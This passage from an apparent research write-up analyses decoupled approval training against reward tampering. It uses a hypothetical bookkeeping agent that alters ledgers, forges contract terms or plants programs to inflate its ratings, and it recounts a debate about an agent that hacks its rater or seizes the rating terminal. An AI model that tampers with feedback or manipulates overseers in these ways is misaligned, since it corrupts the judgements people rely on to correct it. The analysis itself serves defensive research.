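He worried that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about code as abstract as the earlier definition. The hypothetical people would also live very differently from anyone who exists, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. For similar reasons, he wanted to avoid defining values by what people would have said if they had stayed safe.

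He saw the main complication as the AI no longer being isolated from the people deliberating. It has to defend them against other powerful AI systems, and it supplies the help that the hypothetical person got from the computer. It could therefore interfere with their thinking at almost any point, and an AI that simply aimed for a favourable conclusion would have a reason to.

Christiano's proposed safeguard scores the process as well as the conclusion. After each short stretch of deliberation, such as an hour, it rates how much a person would lose by being replaced with the person they have become, from 0 percent if nothing of value has gone to 100 percent if everything has. Much later, once the deliberators understand the world better than the original AI did, they score the outcome or the AI's conduct from 0 to 100 percent. The AI's total score is this final score multiplied by the share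 of value that survived each stretch.

Multiplying prevents a long run of good hours from making up for one catastrophic hour. Suppose an AI replaces a person with a compliant robot during one hour out of a thousand, and the robot later gives a final score of 100 percent. The average over the hours would still be 99.9 percent, but the product is zero because nothing of the person survived that hour.

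Less drastic manipulation is harder to prevent. Suppose an honest AI would get a final score of 80 percent, and manipulation would raise it to 100 percent. Manipulation then benefits the AI whenever the hourly scores show a total loss of less than 20 percent. An AI could try to stay under that limit by making many small changes that nobody notices.

When a commenter raised a similar worry about hidden changes that build up, Christiano replied that a change large enough to corrupt the final judgement should get an hourly score near zero. He acknowledged that this requires the hourly judges to understand whatever the AI understands about its effects on people. They need to know whether something is interfering with people's deliberation, but not what people ultimately value.

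The product is also very sensitive to small losses. If each hour reduces it by 0.01 percent, about 90 percent remains after a thousand hours but only about 42 percent after a year. This matters less if the losses are the same whatever the AI does, because a common factor doesn't change the ranking of its options. Christiano expected many problems with combining the scores this way, but he thought the direction was promising.

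*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, develops the real-world approach as a chain of delegates. A person looks at the future people their AI could bring about, who by default are versions of themselves a day later, and picks the one they would most trust to make the next choice. That person picks a successor in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the AI takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best. This assumes an AI that answers questions about its predictions honestly, and the report is mainly about how to train one.

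The report separates the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it, so that the AI can't raise a world's score by manipulating its inhabitants into being easily satisfied. Decoupled approval similarly protects its ratings by having each action rated at a step where the agent may have taken a different one.

However, people who judge from inside a real future can be biased towards it. Christiano noted that under any form of decoupled reinforcement learning, overseers might rate their own world much higher than the alternatives. For instance, they might keep quiet about an early mistake if correcting it meant choosing a history in which they never existed. Deliberators working from a snapshot don't know which action the agent executed, so they aren't biased towards its results in this way.

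The report also considers manipulation that nobody can detect. In its example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Neither the person nor an observer could say when something went wrong. But the person had no strong preference beforehand about which advertisement to watch, and after almost any other they would have thought the paperclip plan a bad idea. The report proposes using the average verdict across all the futures that looked equally good in advance.

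This remedy can fail when the conditions people are used to are rare among those being averaged. If people slowly went mad in most breathable atmospheres, the average verdict would come from people who had gone mad. The report therefore gives extra weight to conditions close to those people are used to. A designer could likewise favor familiar conditions when choosing the setting for a simulated deliberation.

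### Nesov's reply and Christiano's answer

Vladimir Nesov, who discussed the real-world version with Christiano online, saw an advantage in keeping the reflection hypothetical. At first, an AI can only roughly predict what any long reflection would conclude. If it acts too forcefully on bad predictions while real people are still deliberating, it may damage the deliberation, leaving no sound conclusion to discover. The output of a fixed program doesn't change, so an AI that starts out badly wrong can correct itself once it computes the output more precisely. Nesov added that this works only if the definition isolates the process from the AI.

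He also saw an advantage in using real people, because nobody has to define an imitation of them. A useful imitation must take little compute to run and have no systematic tendencies that the original person lacks. Only an exact copy would clearly meet the second condition, but it would take a lot of compute. Nesov therefore suggested that a period of real deliberation under an AI's protection could give people time to work out how to define a hypothetical deliberation.

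Christiano answered that a hypothetical process may not need imitations that take little computing power. An AI could reason about what a slow but faithful copy of a person would do, which he considered almost the same task as reasoning about the person. Such predictions, if well calibrated, can take far less computing power than a human brain uses, while a perfect imitation would probably take far more. Nesov replied that predictions good enough to rely on would have to reproduce the person's way of making decisions, so one would still have to ask whether the imitation is faithful.

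Christiano's answer concerns the resources a hypothetical deliberation would require. It doesn't rebut Nesov's argument about correcting errors, which also applies to decoupled approval. Suppose a designer trains the bookkeeping agent on predictions of the deliberation from a model that takes little compute to run, and discovers after a month that the predictions were too favourable to altering the records. If the snapshots and other inputs are in storage, the designer can run the full deliberation on a sample of the old queries and retrain the agent on the results. By contrast, auditors whose views have changed after a month of reading altered ledgers cannot return to their earlier views. In both cases, the company still has to repair whatever the agent did to its real records during that month.

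## Handling verdicts that arrive late and cost a great deal

If each deliberation takes a week and the agent acts once a minute, about 10,000 verdicts are pending at any time. The algorithm by Uesato and colleagues requires each verdict before the next action. The delayed protocol and worked numbers below are additions to their work.

### The protocol with a delay

Suppose a deliberation lasts as long as L of the agent's steps. The query from step t then goes through these stages.

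1. The training program takes a snapshot of the state S_t and draws an executed action A_t and a query action K_t independently from the current policy.
2. The program stores K_t, and the probability the policy gave it, where the agent cannot read them.
3. The agent carries out A_t and then the next L − 1 actions while the deliberation runs on the snapshot.
4. The learning algorithm receives δ(S_t, K_t) + C, where C is whatever the agent's actions since step t have added to the report.
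5. The algorithm updates the policy, which verdicts on older queries may have changed since step t.

With a delay of one step, only A_t can affect the report. With a delay of L steps, L actions can, and drawing K_t separately from A_t does not make it independent of the others. The corruption cancels only if C is independent of K_t, which requires the new condition that no action the agent executes while a verdict is pending depends on the query being judged.

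An agent that can read its own pending queries could break this condition. Suppose it comes to alter the records whenever a verdict on altering them is pending, and to work otherwise. The reports are then 10 for altering and 1 for working, as in ordinary approval training, even though the program drew the two actions separately at every step.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly assumes that when an agent learns a reward function from data its users provide, the data stays private and has no influence on later states of the agent's world. To keep pending queries private, the designer can use a separate copy of the agent's model to propose each query, then delete that copy's memory and keep the queue on a machine the agent cannot access.

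Corruption can also depend on the query when some deliberations take longer than others. Suppose the uncorrupted verdicts are 1 for working and 0 for altering the records, and the deliberators need one step to rate working but two to rate altering. The agent alters the records on half its steps, and one or more alterations during the wait add a total of 10 to the report. Corruption then adds an average of 5 to the verdict on working and 7.5 to the verdict on altering, so the reports average 6 and 7.5, and training favours altering. Holding every verdict until two steps after the query raises the average for working to 8.5, which restores its lead of 1 over altering.

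Training the policy on the deliberators' first impression of K_t is a problem because it makes the agent's next actions depend on K_t while the final verdict is still pending. The policy should therefore be trained only once per query, when the final verdict arrives.

### Verdicts on an old policy's queries

Meeting this condition is not enough if the policy changes before the verdict arrives. Corruption cancels because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, which is true only when the query is sampled from the same policy whose gradient the algorithm uses.

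Suppose the agent altered the records on 50 percent of its steps when the program drew the query, and alters them on 80 percent by the time the verdict arrives. In this example, a positive gradient makes altering more probable, which is the opposite of the sign convention for θ in the earlier examples.

| Query | Old probability | New probability | Ratio, new to old | Gradient, new policy | Gradient, old policy |
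|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The old policy proposed each action half the time, so the new policy's gradient averages 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3 instead of 0. At least one alteration is almost certain during a long wait, so if one is enough to add 10, the corruption averages 10 and pushes the policy by −3α, where α is the step size.

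Corruption that raises every report pulls the policy back towards the one that proposed the queries. Here that earlier policy altered less, so the push discourages altering. If the agent had instead cut its alterations from 50 to 20 percent of steps, the average gradient would be +0.3 and the corruption would push by +3α towards altering. The true verdicts would push against altering by only 0.1α, so training would undo the agent's improvement.

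In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) derived the same effect for language models trained on untampered rewards. When the samples come from an older policy, adding a constant to every reward also trains the model to imitate that policy. They show that a small constant can be useful because it keeps the model close to behaviour the data cover. When an agent can tamper, however, its actions determine the size of the constant.

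The table shows two ways to remove the bias. Weighting each verdict by the ratio of new to old probability gives 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0. Using the old policy's gradient gives 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. The ratio requires storing only one number per query, and the average update is the one the current policy would get from true verdicts. The old gradient requires keeping a copy of the old network, and it gives a direction that would improve the old policy. That direction is still right for the current policy in the ledger example, but it may not be for a neural network that has changed a lot.

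Ratios work only if the stored probabilities are accurate. If the program recorded the old probability of altering as 0.45 instead of 0.5, the corruption would push by about 0.32α towards altering, more than twice as hard as the true verdicts push towards working. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, points out that two computing systems running the same model can assign different probabilities to the same text, and that small differences compound over a long output. Ratios can also become very large, so developers often cap them and accept some bias. Capping them at 1 in the example leaves an average gradient of −0.06, a fifth of the original bias.

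The problem is worse when an action is a long text, because the action's ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (the word fragments a language model produces). If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more probable under the new policy, the ratio is about 21,000. Cao and colleagues consider the full correction impractical for language models because its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the text.

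Osband measured how much delay hurts learning when nobody tampers. A network was trained to name handwritten digits using answers given by a version of itself 1,000 updates older, and was told only whether each answer was right. Without correction, it got 90 percent wrong, no better than guessing. With exact ratios, the error fell to roughly 8 percent after 10,000 updates. Osband's own rule reached 2 percent without ratios by giving little weight to surprising failures and much more to surprising successes.

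That rule would be risky here because its weights depend on the reported reward, so the same corruption on every query no longer has the same effect on each. If every report contained an extra 10 and nothing subtracted it, the rule would push an agent towards altering even if it works on 90 percent of its steps.

Developers of language models already accept some delay, because training is faster when a model generates answers and learns from them in parallel. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, report stable training on samples 50 updates old, and the gains of the method in *COPC* (2026) persist at a delay of 64 steps. A week of deliberation, though, could span thousands of updates. Slower learning reduces the harm from delay. In the analysis in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), each extra episode of delay adds a penalty proportional to the learning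 rate.

The simplest solution is to leave the policy unchanged while verdicts are pending, which removes the need for ratios between old and new policies. The designer collects a batch of queries, waits for all the verdicts and then makes one update. But 1,000 updates would take 19 years with week-long deliberations, or six weeks if the simulation finished each deliberation in an hour.

### How many deliberations a comparison takes

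In the original ledger example, only an alteration at the latest step corrupts a report. If the agent is equally likely to work or alter, half the reports contain an extra 10, so the reports on either action have a standard deviation of 5. With n deliberations per action, the estimated difference between working and altering has a standard error of √(25/n + 25/n). The true difference is 1, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.5 takes 200 deliberations per action, or 400 in total. Without corruption, one deliberation per action would give the difference exactly.

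The number of deliberations needed per action grows with the square of the corruption, so a bonus of 100 would require 20,000. For a bonus of 10, the number falls from 200 to 38 if the agent alters the records on only 5 percent of steps. It also falls if the corruption is nearly constant, as when almost every pending verdict receives the same bonus of 10.

Uesato and colleagues used roughly 100 million ratings for a typical agent. At 400 ratings per comparison, that would be enough to settle 250,000 comparisons as precisely as in the example. If each rating took an hour of thought, a single comparison would take 400 hours. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms use data inefficiently, but they cite approval-trained agents that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft tasks from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

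A standard way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average report, from every report. As *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains, this leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates vary much less. In the ledger example, it lowers their standard deviation from 3.7α to 2.5α, so the agent needs fewer than half as many verdicts. The remaining noise comes from not knowing which reports are corrupted.

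Rating two actions at the same step saves far more. If the deliberators rate both working and altering, and the program releases the two verdicts together, the reports are either 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. The difference is 1 every time, so two deliberations do the work of 400. To train on such pairs, the program draws two queries, K and K′, and changes the policy by

½ α · (report on K − report on K′) · (∇log π(K | S) − ∇log π(K′ | S)).

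Any bonus that both reports share cancels in the first bracket, so it cannot move the policy even if the gradients come from a newer policy than the queries. This also solves the problem of outdated policies as far as corruption is concerned. Language model developers often use a similar baseline. In some of Osband's experiments, for instance, it is the mean reward of ten responses to the same prompt. Pairing fails if the corruption affects the two reports differently, and a pair provides no learning signal if both queries are the same action.

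### Predicting the verdict

Even two deliberations per step are too many for an agent that needs millions of steps. The usual solution is to train a second model, a predictor, to estimate the verdict. The designer runs the full deliberation on a small, random share of queries and trains the predictor on the results. The predictor rates all the other queries immediately, so most of the agent's training no longer has to wait. While a query awaits full deliberation, the designer should not train the policy on a predicted rating for it, because the agent's later actions would then depend on that rating.

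In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict slow judgments from a few slow ones and many quick ones. They collected 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who estimated quantities or checked politicians' claims and could revise their answers over time. The dataset was a poor test because slow answers were only somewhat more accurate than quick ones, and the differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The longest judgments took only a few minutes, but the approach suits simulated deliberators because a program can record their opinion after a minute and again after a year.

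More recent work has greatly reduced the number of examples a predictor needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with fewer than 20,000 judgments and matched a standard method that used 200,000. For each prompt, their system generated 16 responses and had the judge compare the pair about which the predictor was least certain. The judge was a larger model that simulated human raters. The researchers expect a thousandfold reduction at a million judgments, but this is an extrapolation.

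Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) report in *GFRIEND* that predictors trained on small, artificially expanded datasets performed as well as those trained on large ones. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) is closer to the present case because its labels take a lot of computation to produce. Its predictors score single steps of a model's reasoning and are trained on labels from many simulated continuations. Their performance levelled off after a small fraction of the data, apparently because noisy labels limited them more than a shortage of examples did.

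A predictor that needs few examples can still make many mistakes. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined existing quality measures with criteria written by a language model, and needed only about 80 human ratings to set their weights. The combined measure agreed with people's rankings up to 33.4 percent better than a plain language model judge. With one of the two models tested, the rank correlation was still only about 0.15 to 0.38, depending on the task. If there are no ties, this means it ordered 57 to 69 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68 percent of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers.

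The effect of such errors depends on whether they are random. If the predictor had a 68 percent chance of ranking any given pair correctly, training would be slower but would still move the agent in the right direction on average. If it always ranked the same 32 percent of pairs wrongly, training would teach the agent the wrong choice on those pairs. None of these studies predicted the outcome of a months-long deliberation, which could be considerably harder.

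### What a predictor adds to the risk

Decoupling does not protect against the predictor's own errors, because they differ from query to query. If the predictor rates altering the records at 1.2 and working at 1, the agent learns to alter them even if no tampering has affected the ratings.

The full deliberations can correct this on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off in the related problem of estimating how good a system is. A few true labels alone give a noisy estimate and many quick predictions alone give a biased one, but combining them can remove the average error. In training, suppose one query in a hundred gets a full deliberation. The program uses the predicted rating for the other 99, and for that one it adds 100 times the true verdict minus the prediction. If a query about altering has a predicted rating of 1.2 and a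 true verdict of 0, it counts as 1.2 on 99 occasions and as −118.8 on the hundredth, which averages to 0.

This makes the ratings very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 12. A predictor with a tenth of the error would reduce that to 1.2. The formula also multiplies any corruption in the deliberation's report by 100, so it works best on the difference between paired verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most statistical methods of this kind assume earlier answers do not affect which cases get a label. An agent's queries change as it learns, but each update is still right on average if every query has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of getting a label.

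An agent could also tamper with the predictor's training data. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Myopic optimization does not directly reward such influence, but any corruption that still gets into the data does more damage than it would without a predictor. If 1,000 deliberations train a predictor that rates a million queries, each deliberation affects 1,000 ratings on average.

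Corruption that is equal for all queries can also mislead the predictor if its training data come from periods with different policies. In the earlier confounding example, the pooled reports favoured altering, and a predictor trained on them would too. The correction used in Q-learning prevents this. Training on comparisons between verdicts released together also prevents it, because adding the same bonus to both verdicts doesn't change which is higher.

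*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines a learning process as uninfluenceable if the reward function it learns depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. Deliberations that run on stored snapshots come closer to this standard than live raters do, but the agent's policy still determines which queries the deliberations rate.

Finally, an agent that can reach the predictor's stored parameters can change every later rating. The survey illustrates this with a simulated agent that should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. Switches in the agent's world set the reward for each, and stepping on a switch flips that reward between −1 and +1, so the agent can give itself a positive reward for collecting rocks. A change to a neural network's parameters would rarely shift all its ratings equally. If it raised the rating of altering by 3 and the rating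 of working by 1, altering would lead by 3 to 2 until someone restored the original parameters. The designer can keep the parameters on a machine the agent cannot write to and check their hash before each use, but every retraining changes the parameters and requires a new trusted hash.

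## Effects that raise some verdicts more than others

An alteration that adds 10 points to every report gains nothing under decoupled training, but it can gain if it adds them only to reports about altering. An action is self-aggrandizing if executing it raises the reported verdict on that action more than on others. Such actions violate the assumption behind the proofs by Uesato and colleagues, who suggest that decoupling might still work if the agent rarely chooses them. They suspect that the rarity of such actions helped in their simulated 3D world, where the assumption does not hold. In the main task there, their decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered in 6 percent of episodes, the same rate as an agent trained on secure rewards. They left a closer analysis to future work, so the formula and calculations below are additions to their work.

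*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already used the word "decoupled" for states. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the reward it sees there is falsely high, it never gets evidence against it. The paper studied agents that can also learn about a state while in other states. Decoupled approval applies the same idea to actions. The agent gets some verdicts on altering the records when it has just worked, but it gets others just after an alteration, and these can outweigh the first group.

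### The general formula

Take a fixed state S, and let c(a, k) be the average corruption in the report on action k when the agent has executed action a. (With two arguments, c means the corruption itself. The channel function in the protocol takes three.) The average report on k is then

R(k) = δ(S, k) + Σₐ π(a | S) · c(a, k).

The sum uses the policy's ordinary probabilities because the procedure draws the queried and executed actions independently. In ordinary approval training, the queried action is also the executed one, so the average report is δ(S, k) + c(k, k).

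The average policy-gradient update follows in two steps.

1. Weight each query by its probability: α · Σₖ π(k | S) · R(k) · ∇log π(k | S).
2. Replace π · ∇log π with ∇π, which gives α · Σₖ R(k) · ∇π(k | S).

Training therefore pushes the agent toward higher values of R, the true verdict plus the corruption averaged over the agent's choices. If c(a, k) is the same for every k, the corruption adds the same constant to every value of R, and that constant drops out, as in Proposition 7.

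The formula also weights the uneven corruption from each executed action by how often the agent takes that action, so an action taken on 1 percent of steps contributes 1 percent of its corruption.

### The threshold in the ledger example

Now suppose altering the records adds 10 to reports on altering and nothing to reports on working. This might happen if the altered ledger showed invented savings from past alterations. If q is the probability that the agent alters the records, reports on altering average 10q and reports on working average 1.

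| Probability of altering | Average report on working | Average report on altering | Average update, decoupled | Average update, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | +0.02α | −0.43α |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.81α |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | −0.16α | −1.44α |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | −1α | −2.25α |

A positive update makes working more probable. Under decoupled training, altering becomes more probable only when q is above 1/10. Ordinary training has no such threshold, because every report on altering comes just after an alteration and is therefore 10.

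Altering becomes more likely above a threshold equal to the gap between the true verdicts divided by the size of the corruption. If the gap were 1 point and the alteration added 100, the threshold would be 1 percent. It would also be 1 percent if the alteration added 10 points and the deliberators rated altering only 0.1 below working.

An alteration can also win by lowering the reports on working. Suppose it lowers them by 10 and leaves reports on altering unchanged, for example by planting a memo that says another team already matches the invoices. Working then averages 1 − 10q and altering averages 0. Working's lead is the same as before, so the threshold is again 1/10.

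Ordinary approval training would handle this second case correctly. The agent would receive 1 after working and 0 after altering, and it would never receive a report on working after an alteration. Decoupling therefore allows a kind of corruption that cannot occur in ordinary training, but only if the agent tampers often enough.

With two actions, the important quantity is how much more an alteration adds to the report on altering than to the report on working. That difference is 10 in both cases here. It was 3 for the auditors who mistook alterations for money-saving corrections, which is why altering became more likely when its probability was above one third.

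When an agent has many ways to tamper, the result depends on which reports each one raises. Suppose the agent has 50 ways of altering the records and uses each on 1 percent of its steps. If each adds 10 only to reports on itself, the reports on each average 0.1, which is lower than the average for working, even though the agent tampers half the time. If each adds 10 to reports on all 50, the average rises to 5, which is higher than the average for working. The second case seems more likely for an agent that writes text, because forged evidence for altering the records would probably support any wording of the proposal.

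### Where training settles

Below the threshold, training makes altering rarer, which reduces the corruption and increases the lead of working over altering. Above it, each alteration raises the average report on altering, so the agent alters more. Training can therefore end with an agent that always works or one that always alters, depending on which side of the threshold it starts.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) analyses similar feedback loops, in which a model changes the data it later learns from. It calls a model stable if retraining on the data the model produces returns the same model, and optimal if the model scores best when each model is scored on the data it produces. A model can have either property without the other. In the ledger example, always working and always altering are both stable. Always altering is optimal when judged by the reports, because its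 average report is 10, compared with 1 for always working.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) explains that training that ignores a model's effect on its own data converges to stable points, while training that accounts for the effect leads to optimal ones. Decoupled approval ignores the effect, since an executed action gets no credit for raising the report on the query. This is usually a weakness, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. But it is an advantage when the agent can tamper. The average report over all queries is 1 − q + 10q², which increases with q once q is above 1/20, so an algorithm that raised this average in small steps would start to favour altering at half the decoupled threshold.

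Sometimes neither always working nor always altering the ledger is stable. Suppose honest work exposes old errors in the ledger, and deliberators who read it afterwards rate altering it 2 points higher. Suppose also that alterations themselves corrupt nothing. If the agent always works, altering is rated 2 and working 1, so it starts to alter. If it always alters, altering is rated 0 and working 1, so it goes back to work. Gradual training settles at choosing each action half the time, but an agent that always takes the top-rated action switches back and forth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a comparable problem that has an optimal model but no stable one, and notes that abrupt changes of this kind are common when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

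### An agent that expects to take control

Christiano's critics raised a similar problem in 2014. In one version of his proposal, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Arthur learns from example ratings, which Hugh can enter for any action at any past step, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The predicted rating depends partly on what Arthur expects to do, because Arthur's behaviour now affects what Hugh enters later.

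A reader compared Arthur to a version of AIXI that plans only one step ahead. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximizes the reward it expects to receive. Such an agent might learn that it gets full approval by taking over the terminal where Hugh enters ratings. It might also find an argument that would give Hugh alien values and make him approve of whatever it did. The reader thought Christiano went too far when he wrote that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings.

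Christiano answered with an example of a choice between doing nothing and hacking Hugh. The one-step AIXI compares an unhacked Hugh's rating of doing nothing with a hacked Hugh's rating of hacking, so it hacks if the second is higher. Arthur first estimates the probability that Hugh will be hacked, then uses that same probability to average Hugh's possible ratings of each action. If an unhacked Hugh prefers doing nothing and a hacked Hugh prefers hacking, Arthur hacks only when the estimated probability is high enough.

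This is the general formula for two actions, with Arthur's expectation in place of the policy's probabilities. Suppose Hugh rates doing nothing at 1 and hacking at 0, and a hacked Hugh reverses the two. Hacking then has the higher average whenever Arthur thinks a hack is more likely than not. (The numbers are an added illustration.)

Christiano conceded that the expectation could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Arthur expects to take control and reward the takeover, then taking over has the highest predicted rating, so Arthur does it and the prediction comes true. The expectation that Arthur will leave Hugh alone confirms itself in the same way. Christiano said it was hard to know which would happen, because that depends on lower-level parts of the agent. He still thought Arthur was much less worrying than AIXI, since Arthur had no built-in reason to take over.

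With decoupled training, the outcome depends on behaviour that a designer can observe. An agent that chooses actions by predicting ratings could move from one expectation to the other through reasoning alone, but an agent trained by decoupled approval has to take the tampering action often enough for the inflated reports to outweigh the honest ones. This difference would disappear if the trained agent learned to choose actions by predicting its ratings.

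Christiano considered outsiders the main remaining danger. An outsider might displace Hugh and then approve of the actions that helped them do it. In the worst case Arbital describes, Arthur changes its behaviour because it expects fraudulent ratings, and that change gives the intruder the chance to enter those ratings.

He relied mainly on two measures for protection: having Hugh rate each action as he would if it had not happened, and keeping each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. The reader doubted that limiting an action's length would keep it from containing such a plan. An action could immediately cut the terminal's connection and then take as long as necessary to gain access.

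Small actions also fit badly with long deliberation. A designer will want to use each verdict on a large decision, such as how to reorganize the ledger, instead of on a single keystroke. Uesato and colleagues also expect real uses of approval to involve high-level actions, because these are easier for people to rate. They warn that one such action could start a long series of smaller steps that ends in tampering.

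### Why a long deliberation is more exposed

A long deliberation bases different verdicts on different facts, whereas a hurried rater relies on a general impression. Altering one fact can therefore change some of the deliberation's verdicts without affecting the others.

Suppose the deliberators also rate a proposal to change suppliers. They read 40 documents and find that the decision depends on the early-exit penalty in one contract. If the agent has changed that penalty from $50,000 to $5,000, their verdict on changing suppliers rises from 0 to 1, while their verdicts on working and on altering the ledger stay the same. Training then makes changing suppliers more likely in proportion to how often the agent edits contracts, but it does not make editing contracts more likely.

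A longer argument also has more points where an error can enter. If a conclusion needs 20 facts to be true, changing any one of them can reverse it. Christiano noted that short deliberations are easier to predict and leave less time for unexpected lines of thought. By the same reasoning, the designer of a long deliberation will find it harder to guess which documents need protection. He also listed hindsight, powerful computers and many assistants among the resources Hugh could use. Hindsight means reading records made after the action, which the action could have changed.

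More thinking can also reduce the corruption. Deliberators with enough time can compare the contract with the supplier's copy and notice that the penalty is wrong. If this catches nine forgeries in ten and the deliberators then judge as if the forgery had not happened, the average corruption falls to a tenth of its previous level and the threshold rises tenfold. Forgeries that agree with all the other records would still get through. No published experiment has measured whether longer deliberation reduces corruption more than it makes the corruption uneven.

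Corruption can affect reported numbers much more evenly across actions. In *REALab*, the software behind the 3D world, each rating is the distance between two blocks. An agent that pushes one block two units further from the other adds 2 to the reading, whichever action the rating is about. If it pushes the base block, the change lasts for all later readings.

The same shifts in the blocks only added noise for the approval-trained agents, but they did more harm when the blocks encoded an action. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator, using the blocks to transmit a code number for the demonstrator's action. Random movements often shifted the blocks for a whole episode, so the agents copied the wrong actions. They earned roughly a half or a quarter of what they earned with secure feedback, depending on the method. Uesato and colleagues attributed this mainly to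 how the blocks stored the information.

The effect of a figure in a ledger, like that of the code number, depends on how the reader uses it. Adding $1,000 to an invoice may change nothing, or it may put a supplier over a limit and reverse the verdict on whether to pay.

The formal model in *REALab* does not separate these cases. In its personal assistant example, a single corruption function covers both the user's mental state and biases in the user's information. The software could separate them, because its approver can read facts about the world, such as the number of apples collected, from other sets of blocks. An experiment could let the agent push those blocks and so change a fact behind the verdict without touching the report.

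### Keeping tampering below the threshold

A designer can start training with an agent that rarely tampers, for example by teaching it first from demonstrations of honest bookkeeping. The threshold applies in each state separately, so a low average rate of tampering doesn't guarantee that the agent is below the threshold in every state. An agent that alters the records on 1 percent of steps overall might do so on half its steps at the end of the financial year, and training would strengthen the habit in those states.

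Random exploration can also push the rate too high. The published Q-learning algorithm chooses completely at random on its first visit to a state. With two actions, it alters the records with probability above 1/10 on each of the first four visits, even if its estimates favour working right from the start. Those visits also have the largest step sizes. Exploring less when choosing which action to execute would avoid this.

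An agent can also cross the threshold by chance. At q = 5 percent, the executed action and the query are both alterations on one step in 400. The report is then 10, and the policy-gradient algorithm moves θ by 9.5α towards altering, while a typical step moves it by 0.05α towards working. If α is above about 0.08, one such step raises q past 10 percent. With α = 0.01, it would take about eight such steps in quick succession.

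Delay makes the requirement much stricter. If a verdict takes a week and a single alteration during that time adds 10 to a report on altering, the threshold applies to the chance of at least one alteration in 10,080 steps. To keep that chance below 1/10, the agent must alter the records on fewer than about one step in 96,000. A designer could hardly confirm a rate that low by watching the agent, especially without knowing every form an alteration might take.

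Limiting the size of reports raises the threshold. Suppose true verdicts lie between 0 and 1, as on Hugh's scale, and the training program replaces any report outside that range with the nearest value inside it. At worst, an alteration then makes working score 0 and altering score 1. If the true verdicts are 1 for working and 0 for altering, altering must have a probability above 1/2 for training to make it more likely. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, it needs only about 9 percent, so the limit helps least when the deliberators see little difference between the actions. The limit also works only if the agent has no access to the program that applies it.

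### Sealing the deliberation and comparing verdicts

If the snapshot is out of the agent's reach, the agent can interfere only with the computer or the report, but it could still raise some verdicts more than others. A program planted in the results database could look for verdicts on altering and add 10 to those alone. The designer can prevent this by storing each verdict under a random code and keeping the list of codes elsewhere. The program could then no longer select verdicts by action, but it could still select them by size and raise only the low ones, which might be enough to reverse the order.

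Comparing verdicts on the same action after different executed actions can also expose corruption. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because the correct observations all agree and outnumber the false ones.

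The same vote works for actions. Suppose the bookkeeping agent can also wait, and at most one of its three actions corrupts reports. The verdict on altering is 0 after working, 0 after waiting and 10 after altering, so the majority verdict is 0. Each executed action counts as one vote, however often the agent takes it, which removes the threshold. With only working and altering, the vote would be tied.

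The vote needs several verdicts on the same question, but a real agent executes only one action before the ledger changes, so the vote is practical mainly in a training environment that the designer can reset. It also fails if most of the possible actions are variations on one form of tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that no comparison can detect corruption that is consistent everywhere. They consider their assumption natural for faulty senses but think a supervisor's mistaken evaluations probably need a different analysis.

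The proof's other condition, a source known to be safe, suggests a simpler method. On a random one percent of steps, the training program makes the agent wait instead of taking the policy's action. The program still draws a query from the policy on these steps, and runs deliberations only for them. The corruption in the general formula is then c(wait, k) for every query k. If waiting corrupts nothing, training optimizes the true verdicts no matter how often the agent tampers on other steps. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that Hugh rate an action as if it had not happened. The designer has to recognize only one harmless action instead of every harmful one, and little is lost by skipping the other steps when deliberations take too much compute to run at every step anyway.

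If deliberations are slow, the agent would have to wait for the verdict unless the designer had also sealed the inputs and the report. Waiting also does nothing about changes the agent made at earlier steps.

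## Changes to the world made at earlier steps

If the bookkeeping agent alters the ledger on Monday, the snapshot the designer takes on Tuesday contains the altered ledger. Even if the designer seals that snapshot, draws the query separately and checks every hash, the deliberators will still reason from the false figures. The ledger calculations below are not in the published work.

### What earlier actions can change

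| What the agent changed | Example | Effect on later verdicts |
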